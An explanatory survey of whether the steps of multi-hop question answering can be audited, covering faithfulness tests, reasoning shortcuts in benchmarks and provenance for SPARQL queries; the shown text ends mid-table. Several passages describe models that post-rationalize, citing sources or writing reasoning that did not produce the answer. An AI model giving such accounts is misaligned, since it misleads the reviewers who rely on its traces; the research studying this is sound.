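# Can the steps of a multi-hop answer be audited? Interpretability of models that reason over retrieved or learned knowledge

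## What would an audit trail for a multi-hop answer have to show?

Answering a multi-hop question requires two or more facts linked in a chain. *Differentiable Reasoning over a Virtual Knowledge Base* (Dhingra, Zaheer and colleagues, 2020) introduces a system that answers such questions from text, and gives the example "When was the Grateful Dead's lead singer born?" One fact links the band to Jerry Garcia, and another links Garcia to 1942. Each step of the chain, from an entity through a relation to the next entity, is a hop. Garcia is the intermediate entity, often called the bridge entity in the literature, because the chain passes through him but the question does not name him.

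Many systems that answer questions like this print their steps along with the answer. Interpretability is the study of how a model gets from its input to its output, and for multi-hop questions the main question is whether the printed steps are the ones that led the model to answer 1942.

Dhingra and colleagues define a hop from a set of entities X along a relation R as the set of every entity x′ such that R(x, x′) holds for some x in X. Following "lead singer" from {Grateful Dead} gives {Jerry Garcia}, and following "birth date" from there gives {1942}. The definition uses sets because a relation can lead to several entities. Garcia was the band's lead guitarist and one of its vocalists, so "lead singer" is a simplification. A database that listed every vocalist would return several people after one hop and several birth years after two, and a useful record would have to include how the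 system chose among them.

### Where the facts are

Whatever holds the facts is the knowledge store. Four kinds matter here, and they leave a reviewer with very different things to look at.

A knowledge graph is a database of facts written as subject, relation and object, such as (Grateful Dead, lead singer, Jerry Garcia). Some systems translate the question into a structured query, which a database engine executes exactly. A reviewer can read the relations in the query and look up the facts that matched. Other systems extract the part of the graph around an entity in the question, such as the Grateful Dead, and have a neural network rank the entities in it. The reviewer can then see the candidates and the top-ranked answer, but not the steps that led to it. Lan, He and colleagues (2021), in *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering*, rate this design as less interpretable for that reason.

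A learned memory is a collection of vectors (lists of numbers) that a neural network computes, often from text. The system searches it by similarity. A reviewer can see which entries scored highest and, in Dhingra and colleagues' system, which entities carry the most weight after each hop, but can't read the vector that represents "lead singer".

A language model also holds facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A reviewer without access to the model's internals sees only the question, the answer and any reasoning text in between, and has no stored entry to cite. Researchers with that access can look for Garcia in the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes between input and output, using the methods that Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) survey in *Opening the Black Box*.

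The last kind is text that a search engine fetches at question time and passes to a language model, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. A reviewer can read the search queries, the passages and the citations, but cannot tell from them whether the model used the passages. It may have answered from its weights instead, since its training text very probably contained Jerry Garcia's birth year.

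### Four requirements

A trace is the record of one answer: the intermediate entities, queries, retrieved items and reasoning text. An audit trail is a trace from which a reviewer can check which facts and steps produced the answer. For that, four things have to hold:

- The trace records every step.
- A reviewer can check each step against a source.
- The answer depends on the recorded steps.
- Nothing outside the record did the work.

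A careful reader with access to the sources can check much of the top two. The bottom two are claims about causes, and a trace that looks perfect can fail both.

Suppose a language model with a search tool is asked when the lead singer of the Grateful Dead was born, and it answers 1942. Its trace records two steps, that the lead singer was Jerry Garcia and that Garcia was born in 1942, each with a link to a passage that supports it. But suppose also that the training text tied "Grateful Dead lead singer" to 1942 so strongly that the model would have given the same answer with the search tool switched off. If an engineer changed the year in the birth-date passage to 1952, the model would still answer 1942. The answer comes from an association missing from the trace and does not depend on the recorded steps. A route to the right answer that skips one or more hops is called a shortcut.

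Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call the same failure post-rationalization when it affects citations. They consider a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In their example, two models give the same answer and citation for the capital of Germany, but one took "Berlin" from the document, while the other produced it from its weights and then cited the document because it agreed. Some systems write the whole answer before they look for anything to cite, so those citations cannot be faithful.

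An answer can depend on the recorded steps even when the record is incomplete. Suppose one retrieved passage gives 1942 and another gives 1943, and the user remarked earlier that 1942 sounded right. The model answers 1942. It would have declined to answer without the passages, so the recorded steps mattered. But it chose 1942 over 1943 because of the user's remark, which the trace omits.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put similar demands into the language of information theory. Write P for the prompt, C for the written reasoning and A for the answer. They require three properties:

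- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. Someone who has only the reasoning is left with little uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost nothing to a prediction of the answer.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C. Changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Under the paper's definitions, these properties are not quite logically independent, although the paper says they are. Sufficiency implies completeness because I(P; A | C) can never exceed H(A | C). If the reasoning determines the answer, the prompt can add no further information about it. A rationalization ending in "Garcia's birth year was 1942" is therefore both sufficient and complete, however the model arrived at the year. Only a test of necessity can detect the rationalization, and Jia and colleagues state explicitly that this test requires an experiment, not just a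 transcript.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw four conditions from the philosophy of explanation. The steps must be causally relevant to the conclusion, the conclusion must causally depend on them, the account must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They describe the four as jointly necessary but grant that soundness is not strict, because a model can itself reason badly. That concession seems right for an audit, since a reviewer needs a trace that records bad steps accurately. The requirement above is therefore that each step can be checked, whether or not it passes.

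A trace that shows "every step" should contain the entities, relations and facts that decided the answer, but it can leave out the billions of multiplications a language model performs to reach 1942. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning is a compressed account, and that omitting something is different from misreporting it. By its standard, a trace has enough detail if an observer could reproduce the model's prediction from it, though the paper acknowledges that such a trace can still omit a cue that swayed the model. Barez and colleagues do not require a line for each internal computation either. The right level of detail is easier to choose for multi-hop questions than for open-ended reasoning, because the hops already divide the reasoning into steps.

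### Faithful, plausible, correct

A trace is faithful if it shows what determined the answer, and plausible if it convinces its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who rate an explanation do not know how the model reached its output, or they would not need the explanation, so their ratings can only measure plausibility.

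To show that an explanation can help users without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is faithful without exception, and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and inputs. The degree can also differ within a single trace. For example, the answer might depend on the line about 1942 but not on the line about Garcia. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that most tests grade a whole response and do not look at what each step contributes.

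A system can also reach the right answer through a wrong step, and scoring only the answer will miss the error. Mark Lindsay, the lead singer of Paul Revere & the Raiders, was also born in 1942, according to a passage reproduced in *Search-in-the-Chain* (2023). A system that confused the two bands would therefore identify the wrong man but still give the right year. Lan and colleagues use the term "spurious reasoning" for database queries that have the wrong meaning but happen to return the right answer.

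| What the system did | What the trace contains | Answer | Steps | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up Garcia, then his birth year | Garcia, 1942 | right | right | yes |
| Produced 1942 from its weights, then added the steps | Garcia, 1942 | right | right | no |
| Confused the bands and looked up Lindsay's birth year | Lindsay, 1942 | right | wrong | yes |
| Looked up Garcia in a source that misprints the year | Garcia, 1924 | wrong | wrong | yes |

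A reviewer with a good reference book can catch the Lindsay error and the misprint. The traces in the top two rows are identical, so a reviewer can't tell them apart by reading them.

### Interventions and their controls

We can distinguish them by changing one fact, step or internal state and observing whether the answer changes as predicted. There are three common ways to intervene.

The crudest test is to remove something. If an auditor deletes the passage with Garcia's birth date, a system that relied on it should fail or decline to answer. Replacing something allows a more specific prediction. If the auditor changes the year in the passage to 1952, the answer should become 1952, and if the auditor changes the trace to name a singer born in a different year, the answer should become that year. Scrambling keeps all the material but breaks the links within it. If the auditor shuffles the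 birth dates among all the people in the store, the answer should become whichever date is now next to Garcia's name.

Each of these needs a control that makes an equally large but irrelevant change, because damage of any kind can make a system fail. If deleting the birth-date passage makes the answer disappear, the cause might be the shorter prompt, so the experimenter also deletes a passage of the same length about the band's amplifiers. For the replacement, a good control is to change a nearby detail, such as the year of Garcia's death from 1995 to 1985, which should not affect the answer. For the scramble, the control is to shuffle an equal number of birthplaces. The experimenter then looks at the difference between the intervention's effect and the control's, because the size of either one alone is weak evidence.

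*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. Researchers had been training small classifiers, called probes, to read properties such as a word's part of speech from these internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the directions in the vectors from which a probe could read the property, and measured whether the model got worse at predicting words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, and if that did as much harm, they drew no conclusion about use. In another control, they gave the property back in explicit form. If performance recovered, that would suggest that the loss of the property accounted for the damage.

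The random control helps show whether the damage comes from losing the targeted information or from the size of the removal. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the procedure on the language model BERT. Removing information about grammatical dependencies with the original method reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 8.74%, but removing the same number of random directions reduced it even further, to 4.67%. The method removed so much that almost any choice of directions would have caused severe damage. With a more precise method, removing the targeted information did clear harm, while the random removal did almost none. One random draw may not be enough, since *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that the effects of random choices vary so widely that a single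 draw can make a relevant feature look irrelevant.

The choice of question matters as much as the choice of control. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026), a study of how language-model systems manage stored memories, screens its synthetic test questions for three conditions: the chosen item supports the answer, the model cannot produce the answer from prior knowledge, and the remaining items are not enough without the chosen one. The paper presents these as behavioural checks on one model, not as proofs. A question about Jerry Garcia's birth year would almost certainly fail the prior-knowledge check with any large language model. The Grateful Dead example is therefore useful for illustration, but a question about an invented band and singer would make a better test.

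Even with a suitable question and a matched control, an unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. If an experimenter deletes Garcia's birth year from the store, the system may fall back on a second copy elsewhere in the store or in the weights. The answer then stays at 1942 even though the system had been using the deleted copy. Replacing the entry helps, because a system that reads the altered entry can give a specific wrong answer. But Mark Lindsay was also born in 1942, so if the experimenter swapped Garcia for him, a system that followed every hop would still answer 1942.

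## Can a model answer correctly without taking the hops?

A right answer to a multi-hop question is weak evidence that a model took the hops, because many such questions allow a shortcut. Much of the early evidence of this comes from two datasets, HotpotQA and WikiHop. HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions, which crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia articles. In its usual form, the model receives the two paragraphs that the question's writer used, along with eight distractor paragraphs that share words with the question. A WikiHop question consists of an entity and a relation, and the model reads a set of documents and picks the answer from a list of candidates.

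### Four kinds of shortcut

A model can sometimes find the answer just by knowing what type of thing it must be. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) gives a HotpotQA question about the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The intended route goes from the reserve to the bonobo, then to "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs provided describes an animal, so a model can take the name from that paragraph and ignore the reserve. A list of candidate answers makes this even easier. *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) shows a WikiHop question about a man's employer where only one candidate, a Mexican university, is an organization that could employ him.

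In other cases, a single passage is enough. One HotpotQA question is about the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended chain runs from the family to the Oberoi Group to Delhi. But Chen and Durrett point out that the sentence placing the group's head office in Delhi shares so many words with the question that a model can find it by word matching.

A model can also find two facts separately and never connect them, which Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call disconnected reasoning in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* Their example is a question about which country became independent in the year the Cold War started. A careful reader finds 1947 and then looks for a country that became independent that year. But if only one passage is about the start of the Cold War and only one gives a date of independence, a model can pick out each passage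 on its own and answer India. Its trace would cite the right two passages, even though the model didn't use the year to choose the country.

The last kind needs no passages. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) uses a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Games. But Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" often appear together in training text, and a model may have learned that association directly. It could even ignore her and complete "the country of" with a very common country.

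### What single-hop models scored

The simplest way to find shortcuts is to build a model that can't take two hops and see how well it does. Min and colleagues trained BERT to read each HotpotQA paragraph alone and to answer from whichever paragraph seemed most likely to contain an answer. It scored 67.1 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100. The best system on the public leaderboard at the time scored 69.8. When they cut each question to five tokens starting from the question word, the model still scored 52.1.

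On 200 bridge questions, the HotpotQA questions that run through an intermediate entity, graduate students also did nearly as well with one of the two needed paragraphs missing (82.1 F1) as with all ten paragraphs (87.4 F1). Some of them may have known the missing fact already, but Min and colleagues also went through 100 bridge questions by hand and judged that only 27 needed both hops. Another 35 had distractors too weak to compete with the answer, 26 contained more conditions than necessary, 8 were ordinary one-hop questions, and 4 were excluded because of faulty answers. Comparison questions, such as which of two writers was born first, were harder to answer from one paragraph, and the single-paragraph model was close to chance on those that needed both facts.

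Chen and Durrett set a model the easier task of picking the sentence that contains the answer, and had it score each sentence separately. It succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA and 66.1% of WikiHop, against about 5% and 7% for random choice. Another model, trained on the WikiHop questions and candidate answers without the documents, chose the right candidate 59.7% of the time.

That 59.7% weakens the case for using WikiHop accuracy to support a trace. *Explore, Propose, and Assemble* (Jiang, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for WikiHop that selects documents one after another and arranges them as a tree of reasoning chains. One chain goes from a haunted-castle ride to the Efteling amusement park, then to the village of Kaatsheuvel and the municipality of Loon op Zand. The system reached 67.2% on the development set, higher than any model published at the time, but only 7.5 points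 above the model with no documents. Accuracy alone is therefore very weak evidence that the chains are genuine. They may still be, and Jiang and colleagues checked them separately against chains that people had annotated.

To test whether multi-hop models actually use such shortcuts, *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) added misleading paragraphs to HotpotQA questions. One question is about the title that the football-statistics body IFFHS gave to Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. Only one of the original paragraphs mentions such a vote, so a model can answer without identifying the father. Jiang and Bansal added an altered copy in which somebody else was voted "World's Best Defender". The correct answer is still "World's Best Goalkeeper", but a model now has to work out whose title the question is about. With additions like this, the share of questions that a strong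 baseline answered exactly right fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. The score of a version also trained to mark its supporting sentences fell less, from 43.1% to 34.0%.

After training on the altered data, the baseline recovered to 37.7%. This is weak evidence that it had learned to take the hops, because Min and colleagues saw a similar recovery in a model that can't combine paragraphs. They replaced the distractors with paragraphs chosen to fool this single-paragraph model, which cut its F1 from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining brought it back to 60.1, so the model must have found new shortcuts.

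In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested whether HotpotQA systems could answer the sub-question for each hop. Several leading systems failed a large portion of the sub-questions even when they had answered the full question correctly. A neural model wrote the sub-questions, so some failures may come from odd wording, but a system that can't name Schmeichel's father probably didn't identify him on the way to its answer.

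### Measuring disconnected reasoning

Trivedi and colleagues turned the idea of unconnected facts into a test that works on any model. Write C for all the paragraphs and F for the supporting facts among them. The tester splits F into two non-empty parts, F₁ and F₂, and runs the model twice:

- once on C without F₁,
- once on C without F₂.

The tester then keeps whichever answer the model gave with more confidence. If that answer is right, the model reached it without ever receiving all the facts together. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split n supporting facts into two groups, and success on any one split counts as disconnected reasoning.

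XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but by the test's estimate only 17.5 of those points came from connecting facts. A much simpler and older neural network got roughly as many points from connecting facts, so nearly all the apparent progress between the two came from better disconnected reasoning. To check the method, Trivedi and colleagues ran it on a model that reads one paragraph at a time. As expected, that model scored almost the same on the split inputs as on the full ones.

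The result on evidence is more worrying for audit trails. XLNet trained on the split inputs could identify the correct supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2, again without seeing them together. A list of the right sources therefore doesn't prove that the model connected them.

The test can misclassify a model's reasoning if the model learned the missing fact in training. For example, a model that has learned that the Cold War began in 1947 can use the year to find India even after the tester deletes the passage, but the test will still count this as disconnected reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge the problem. It is likely to be much bigger for current language models, which store far more facts in their weights than XLNet did.

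As a remedy, they also proposed giving the model several versions of each question, some with a supporting fact missing, and requiring it to recognise when the paragraphs are insufficient. The model gets credit only if it judges every version correctly. This lowered the answer score achievable through disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7.

### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

The same group then designed a dataset to discourage shortcuts. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) explain in *MuSiQue* why a model might skip hops. Suppose it gets each hop right with probability p, and can answer the last hop without the earlier ones with probability r. If the hops are independent, taking all k of them succeeds with probability pᵏ, while skipping to the last succeeds with probability r regardless of k. At p = 0.9, taking every hop of a four-hop question gives the right answer about 66%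 of the time, so a shortcut with r = 0.7 is the better strategy. They wanted questions with r below pᵏ.

MuSiQue builds about 25,000 questions of two to four hops from existing single-hop questions. For example, it links "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). To check that such a link is necessary, MuSiQue removes the intermediate entity from the later question and gives the question to trained models, along with the right passage and nine distractors. It discards the question if the models can still find the answer, and only 26.5% of later questions passed this test. It keeps an opening question only if models can't answer it without a passage, and 74.5% passed. MuSiQue also draws distractors from passages that answer other questions in the pool, and no single-hop question, answer or supporting passage in its training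 set appears in its test set.

They then ran deliberately handicapped models on MuSiQue and on two older datasets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. The figures are F1 scores for the answer:

| What the model could use | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| The paragraphs but not the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| The question but no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
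| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

Both the filter and the careful split lowered the one-paragraph model's score. Without the filter, it would have scored 59.2 instead of 32.0. With an ordinary random split, it would have scored 85.1, and a model that never saw the question would have scored 69.5.

Still, I would not call MuSiQue shortcut-free.

The design that scored 37.8 through disconnected reasoning scored 47.3 on the full questions, so even on MuSiQue, disconnected reasoning could account for up to four fifths of its score. The proportion was about the same on 2WikiMultihopQA, at 63.4 out of 79.5. MuSiQue's questions were harder and fewer of them were open to shortcuts, but a correct answer was not much better evidence that the model had connected the hops. A stricter version of MuSiQue pairs each question with an unanswerable twin and gives credit only if the model tells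 the two apart. On that version, the one-paragraph model scored 2.3 and the best multi-hop model scored 34.8.

The filter also depends on the models used to run it. A question stayed in MuSiQue if models from around 2021 failed without the passage, but a current language model can very probably name Namibia's first president without it. The questions and answers have been public for years, so a newer model may have memorised some of them. A high score today could come from taking the hops, from the older shortcuts or from memory.

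### Removing associations from training text

Filtering paragraphs can't help when the model answers from its weights. Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-hop questions, for this case. They started with about 100,000 candidates and discarded any question whose starting entity and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. Those documents stood in for the training data of commercial models, which is mostly secret. They also dropped questions where a name reveals the intermediate entity, as "University of Washington" does for the United States.

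The researchers ran further checks on each model separately. If a model could still answer after they replaced "Scarlett Johansson" with "the person", they excluded the question as guessable. They also excluded answers in which the model wrote out the intermediate entity first, to test only hops that the model takes without writing them out. They counted only questions where the model knew both individual facts.

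Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8.4% of the remaining questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 7.6%. On average, models scored about three times as high on a comparison set without these precautions. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it answered 92.8% correctly.

Scores varied widely with the type of intermediate entity. The two models scored 82.6% and 84.5% when it was a country, but 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year. One successful chain goes from the Royal University of Law and Economics to Cambodia, then to Cambodia's national anthem, "Nokor Reach". The average is low mostly because years make up 96% of the dataset. Only 166 questions use countries, so the high country scores come from a small sample. An extra check against Google Search results barely changed those scores. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may do better, although larger models in the same family did only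 slightly better than smaller ones.

These results show that models can sometimes combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps. They also show that an unfiltered test can be badly misleading. Yang and colleagues found that, for 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset about celebrities, the subject and answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public training corpus.

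### What a benchmark must control

Suppose a tester wants to evaluate traces with questions about invented bands, where one passage names the singer and another gives the singer's birth year. As in the screening for *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, the model should fail without the passages and with either one alone. The shortcuts in HotpotQA call for two more checks:

- With the band's name blanked out, it should fail. Otherwise the distractors are too weak.
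- Asked for each hop separately, it should succeed. Otherwise a wrong answer to the full question says little about whether it can connect facts.

Every singer also needs a different birth year, so the test can't include both Jerry Garcia and Mark Lindsay, who were born in the same year. If the tester trains a model on some of the bands, the test must use others.

Invented bands can't be used to test facts that a model should already hold in its weights. Testing those requires real entities and a search of the training text like the one behind SOCRATES. Such a search can skew the sample heavily, as the 96% share of year questions shows, so the tester should report results separately for each type of intermediate entity. The tester also has to repeat the checks for every new model, because a question that one model can't answer from memory may be in the next one's training data.

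## What record does a structured query leave?

When a system answers with a structured query, the database engine has to find a matching fact for every hop in the query. The engine can't guess or remember an answer, so it can't take the shortcuts that a model can.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains SPARQL, the standard query language for knowledge graphs on the web. The version in force is W3C's *SPARQL 1.1 Query Language* (2013). Apart from a line that defines the prefix, the question about the Grateful Dead's lead singer looks like this in SPARQL:

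```
SELECT ?singer ?year
WHERE {
  :GratefulDead  :leadSinger  ?singer .
  ?singer        :birthYear   ?year .
}
```

Each line inside the braces is a triple pattern, a fact with blanks in it. The blanks are variables, whose names start with a question mark. W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), a working draft of the next version, defines a binding as a variable paired with the value that fills it. A solution to a query like this one binds all the variables so that every pattern matches a fact.

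Suppose the database holds five facts, each with a label for later use:

| Label | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Grateful Dead | lead singer | Jerry Garcia |
| g | Grateful Dead | lead guitarist | Jerry Garcia |
| b | Jerry Garcia | birth year | 1942 |
| s′ | Paul Revere & the Raiders | lead singer | Mark Lindsay |
| b′ | Mark Lindsay | birth year | 1942 |

The engine can match each pattern separately and then join the results, keeping only the combinations that agree on ?singer:

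| Step | ?singer | ?year | Facts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the lead-singer pattern | Jerry Garcia | | s |
| Match the birth-year pattern | Jerry Garcia | 1942 | b |
| | Mark Lindsay | 1942 | b′ |
| Join on ?singer | Jerry Garcia | 1942 | s, b |

The join removes Lindsay because he doesn't match the lead-singer pattern. A third hop would add another pattern and another join. Engines often choose a faster order, such as finding Garcia first and then fetching only his birth year, but the order doesn't affect the result.

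The SELECT line determines how much of this the user sees. If it listed only ?year, the output would show 1942 but not Garcia, even though the engine had to find him. An auditor should therefore ask for every variable. SPARQL's CONSTRUCT query form builds a set of facts from a template. If the template is the query's own two patterns, it returns the facts s and b themselves.

If the database also listed Bob Weir, another of the band's vocalists, the query would return a second row with 1947. The query's record would not include any later choice between the two rows.

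### Which facts justify the answer

In database research, a result's provenance is the record of which stored facts justify it. The simplest kind, why-provenance, is the set of all facts that contributed to the result. For the query above, it is {s, b}.

A set is not enough when an answer has more than one derivation. Suppose someone asks when the Grateful Dead's lead singer or lead guitarist was born:

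```
SELECT ?year
WHERE {
  { :GratefulDead :leadSinger ?person }
  UNION
  { :GratefulDead :leadGuitarist ?person }
  ?person :birthYear ?year .
}
```

The engine reaches 1942 twice, once through s and b and once through g and b. The why-provenance is {s, g, b}, which doesn't show that the engine could still reach 1942 without s but not without b.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, solved this by turning the labels into algebra. Their method has three basic rules:

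- Facts used together in a join have their labels multiplied.
- Alternative ways of getting the same row have their labels added.
- A fact that is not in the database has the label 0.

The labels can come from any commutative semiring, a system where addition and multiplication follow a few familiar laws: the order of terms doesn't matter, multiplication distributes over addition, and 0 times anything is 0. The system doesn't need subtraction. If the labels stay as letters, the result is a polynomial that shows how the query produced the row.

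In the example, the UNION finds Garcia in two ways, so his row has the label s + g. The join with his birth year multiplies this by b:

(s + g) · b = sb + gb

Each term in sb + gb is one derivation of 1942. To delete a fact, the auditor sets its label to 0. Without s, the formula becomes 0·b + gb = gb, and 1942 remains in the result because Garcia was also the lead guitarist. Without b, it becomes s·0 + g·0 = 0, and 1942 disappears.

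The formula shows in advance whether there is another derivation and which facts it needs, so the auditor doesn't have to wonder about a hidden second copy, as they would with a language model.

An example from Green and colleagues has two result rows with the same why-provenance, {r, s}, where r and s label other facts. One row has the polynomial 2r² + rs, which means the query derives it in three ways: two use r twice and one uses r and s together. The other row has 2s² + rs. If s is wrong, the first row can still be derived from r alone, but the second can't be derived at all.

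These predictions are reliable because Green and colleagues proved that an auditor can change the labels before running the query or afterwards in the formula and get the same result. The change must respect addition and multiplication, as setting a label to 0 does. In slides from the same year, they list tracing deletions and deciding which results to trust among the method's purposes.

Replacing a fact takes a little more work. Changing Garcia's birth year to 1952 means deleting b and adding a new fact. The auditor can tell from the old formula that 1942 will disappear, but has to run the query again to get 1952.

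The same polynomial can also count how many times an answer appears. With every label set to 1, sb + gb equals 2, and SPARQL lists 1942 twice unless the query removes duplicates.

Simpler records take less space but can hide the hops. *PUG* (2018), which presents a system for computing provenance, gives a three-hop query where one answer has the polynomial p³ + 2pqr. The term p³ is a derivation that follows the same link three times. If the auditor only cares which facts have to be present, p³ reduces to p. The other two derivations also need p, so the whole formula reduces to p. That is enough to predict how deletions affect the answer, but it no longer shows that the query took three hops.

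Even the full polynomial omits the order of the hops, because pq equals qp. Grahne and Thomo (2020) point out in *Provenance for Regular Path Queries* that provenance for path queries is more detailed if it includes each path's intermediate vertices. In the running example, that means keeping Garcia's name, as the bindings already do.

Given the query and the database, this record is complete and exact. It contains every derivation, a reviewer can look up each fact, and the engine used nothing else to get the answer. The guarantee covers positive queries, which only combine facts that are present. A query for singers who never played guitar depends on the absence of a fact, and the polynomial has no label for an absent fact. A query that follows a relation any number of times can have infinitely many derivations if the data contain a loop, and in that case Green and colleagues replace the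 polynomial with an infinite series.

### What the record leaves out

Much can go wrong in turning a user's ordinary-language question into a query. Lan and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which a system first links names in the question to entities in the database, often with a ready-made tool. It then translates the question into the outline of a query, fills in entities and relations from the database, and runs the query, but provenance covers only this last step.

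Entity linking can fail because names are ambiguous. The Grateful Dead's debut album has the same title as the band, and a query that started from the album would find no lead singer. Linking can also fail because the stored name differs from the one in the question. *CypherGuard* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a query for films from "United States" that returns nothing because the database stores the country as "United States of America".

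Translation is harder when the wording is subtle. Lan and colleagues compare a question about the first wife of a TV producer with one about the wife of the first TV producer. The wording is almost the same, but "first" restricts the marriage in one question and the producer in the other. If the system attaches "first" to the wrong noun, the query will be wrong even though the engine executes it correctly.

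The facts themselves may be wrong. If the database has the wrong birth year for Garcia, the provenance is still sb, and a reviewer will find the error only by checking b against another source.

Missing facts are harder to notice. If nobody has entered Bob Weir as a vocalist, a query that counts the band's vocalists returns a number that is too low, with no sign that anything is missing. An empty result at least alerts the reviewer, but it can mean that the database has a gap, the system linked the wrong entity, the query is wrong or the question has no answer.

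### Wrong queries that return the right answer

Semantic parsing translates ordinary language into something a computer can execute, such as a SPARQL query. Researchers often call the result a program, and they call a wrong program that returns the right answer spurious.

If the system looks up the birth year of the Grateful Dead's lead guitarist instead of the lead singer, it still gets 1942, which is correct for both. The provenance, gb, records exactly how the system answered the wrong query. Nothing in the execution reveals the error, but a reviewer can see it immediately by comparing the query with the question.

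A system can learn to write such queries through training. Having experts write the correct query for each training question is expensive, so many datasets contain only questions and answers. *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (2018) explains that, without a correct query to compare against, training can only check whether a query returns the right answer.

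*Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) gives a typical training objective. Write x for the question, k for the database, y for the correct answer and z for a candidate program. R(z, k, y) is 1 if running z on k returns y, and 0 otherwise. Training then maximises

Σ p(z | x) · R(z, k, y)

over the candidate programs that a search has found. The lead-singer and lead-guitarist queries both have R = 1, so the objective rewards both.

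Training can even favour the wrong query. Suppose the model currently gives the singer query a probability of 0.1 and the guitarist query 0.3. Training pushes up each query in proportion to its probability, so the guitarist query gets three times the push and its lead grows. The model may then query for the guitarist when the question is about another band's singer, and retrieve the wrong person.

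One remedy is to test each program on several databases. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* uses a dataset in which each statement comes with four images, and the program has to judge whether the statement is true of each. Random guessing gets all four right only 1 time in 16, compared with half the time for a single image. The equivalent test here would be to run both queries on bands whose singer and guitarist are different people.

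Other methods compare programs with each other. Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, run the candidate programs for a question on varied inputs and discard those whose results differ a lot from the majority's. This improved existing parsers on two datasets, but a majority vote can't help if most of the candidates make the same mistake. *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (2021) encourages a parser to translate the same phrase in the same way across related questions. If "lead singer" appears in many questions, the parser should be less likely to choose a translation that only works for the Grateful Dead.

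### How well language models write queries

Language models can now write queries from a question and a description of the database, without special training. Some systems instead let the model explore the graph step by step, but most of the results here are for models that write a whole query at once.

In *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge*, Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026) report the results of a SPARQL competition that their own system won. The system used GPT-5.2, with example queries and a description of the database in the prompt. On DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia, it scored an F1 of 0.72 in English and 0.78 in Spanish. On a company's database, it scored 0.85 in English and 0.81 in German. The runner-up scored between 0.49 and 0.64. Each database had only 50 questions, so the differences between languages mean little. Smeros and colleagues don't break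 the errors down by type or number of hops.

There are larger tests for Cypher, the query language of the graph database Neo4j. Cypher describes facts as arrows between entities, and each hop in a query follows an arrow. Cazzaro, Lennon and Quattoni (2026), in *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation*, ran two leading models on four benchmarks with their reasoning modes switched off:

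| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| CypherBench | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| MindTheQuery | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| Text2GQL-Bench | 65.3 | 63.3 |
| ZOGRASCOPE | 65.7 | 70.9 |

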